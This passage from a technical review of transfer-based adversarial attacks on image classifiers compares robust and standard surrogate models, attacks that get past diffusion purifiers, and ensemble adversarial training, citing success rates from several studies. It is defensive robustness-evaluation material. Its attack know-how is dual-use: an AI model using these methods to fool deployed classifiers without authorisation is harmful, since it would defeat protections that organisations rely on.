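AutoAttack fooled the ResNet-18 half the time, and the two transfer attacks almost never did. Transfer also fails to rank the ResNets reliably. The ResNet-18 looks slightly safer than the ResNet-50 under transfer, though the difference is close to sampling error. Under both AutoAttack and Square Attack, the ResNet-18 is clearly weaker.

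A high transfer rate supports a firmer conclusion than a low one. If an attack transfers on 40% of the test images, then at least 40% of them have a harmful perturbation within the budget that someone can find without the model's weights. A 2% rate shows only that this attack usually fails with these surrogates.

### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also download robust models and use them as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues compared a standard and a robust WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates, and added a robust Swin-B for the ensemble attacks. Using robust surrogates instead of standard ones lowered the success rate against a standard ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, but raised it by about 6 points against robust targets. With ghost networks, for example, success on the standard target fell from 49.36% to 17.95%, while success on the robust Swin-L rose from 0.53% to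 8.16%. The WideResNet and the Swin-L have different architectures, so similar architecture doesn't explain the increase on the Swin-L.

LGV dropped much less on the standard target, from 87.39% to 81.34%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's further training at a high learning rate reduces the surrogate's robustness.

The loss of transfer to standard targets may depend on the budget. At 4/255, PGD often fails on the robust surrogate itself. Wang, Zheng and colleagues fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 32.2% of the time with full access, and the resulting images fooled a standard ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, plain PGD on a robust Swin-B surrogate fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average. They read this as evidence that large budgets exaggerate transfer. Another possibility is that a robust surrogate is insensitive to small, idiosyncratic patterns, so an attack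 with enough budget has to change features that many networks use. The two experiments also used different surrogate architectures, so running the same robust surrogate at both budgets would be a better test.

Robust surrogates therefore don't always improve transfer attacks. Someone testing an unknown model should use both robust and standard surrogates, and a claim that a defence resists transfer is weak if it was tested only with standard ones.

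### Weaknesses shared within a family of defences

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that once an attacker breaks one defence, others of the same kind become exposed. The evidence for adversarially trained classifiers is modest. They used plain PGD to make perturbations of size up to 4/255 on each of four robust networks and tested them on the other three. The success rate averaged 5.8%. OPS averaged only 5.9%, despite its large lead on standard networks.

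These rates are low partly because the targets are hard to fool by any method. Perturbations made on the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, about a third of the 42.0% that PGD achieved with full access to the ViT-B. By contrast, seven attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust network of the same architecture between 0.4% and 2.2% of the time. Robust networks do seem to share some weaknesses, but perturbations made on one usually fail to fool another.

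The result for purifiers is much stronger. Purifiers use blurring, compression or a diffusion model to try to remove the perturbation from an image before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD through a fast diffusion purifier and averaged the gradients over five random runs at each step. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the resulting images got past other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average.

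In these tests, the classifier behind the purifier was always the same ResNet-50, and the attack used its gradients, so only the purifier was unknown. Wang, Zheng and colleagues answer that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, because perturbations made through weak purifiers did poorly against stronger ones. That is a fair reply on whether purifiers share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed if the classifier were also secret, which is the case that matters to a company with a private model.

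### When transfer beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including trying perturbations made on other models. If a transfer attack fools a model more often than PGD with full access, PGD must have missed perturbations that fool the model. Masked gradients are the usual explanation, as Athalye and colleagues noted in their list of warning signs. Too few steps or a bad step size can produce the same result, so the tester should repeat PGD with better settings before concluding that gradients are masked. Both attacks need the same images and the same budget, and the gap between their success rates should exceed the sampling error.

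Combining the PGD and transfer results can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose PGD fools the model on 20% of the images, transfer fools it on 35%, and 10% are in both groups. Then at least 45% of the images have an adversarial perturbation within the budget, so robust accuracy is at most 55%, compared with the 80% upper bound from PGD alone. A low transfer rate doesn't rule out masked gradients, because transfer can also fail when the surrogates are too different from the model.

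Ensemble adversarial training grew out of this kind of discrepancy. In 2017, Tramèr and co-authors found that networks trained on their own FGSM examples could learn to distort the gradient near each training image instead of becoming robust to FGSM. This made the network's own FGSM examples weak, while examples from other networks still worked. They therefore added FGSM examples made on other, fixed networks to the training set, because a network can't weaken those by distorting its own gradients.

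The method improved resistance to the simple transfer attacks of the time, but stronger attacks soon reduced the benefit. In 2017, ensemble attacks by Dong and colleagues and by Sangxia Huang fooled held-out networks trained this way between 23% and 63% of the time. Variance tuning later more than doubled MI-FGSM's success rate against one of these networks, even when the adversarial examples were made on a single standard surrogate.

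Training against PGD has held up better. When Djilani and colleagues raised the budget far above 4/255, only TREMBA, which also queries the target, succeeded more than 30% of the time against a PGD-trained ResNet-50. However, they used only standard networks as surrogates, whereas Huang, like Dong and colleagues, had included robust ones.
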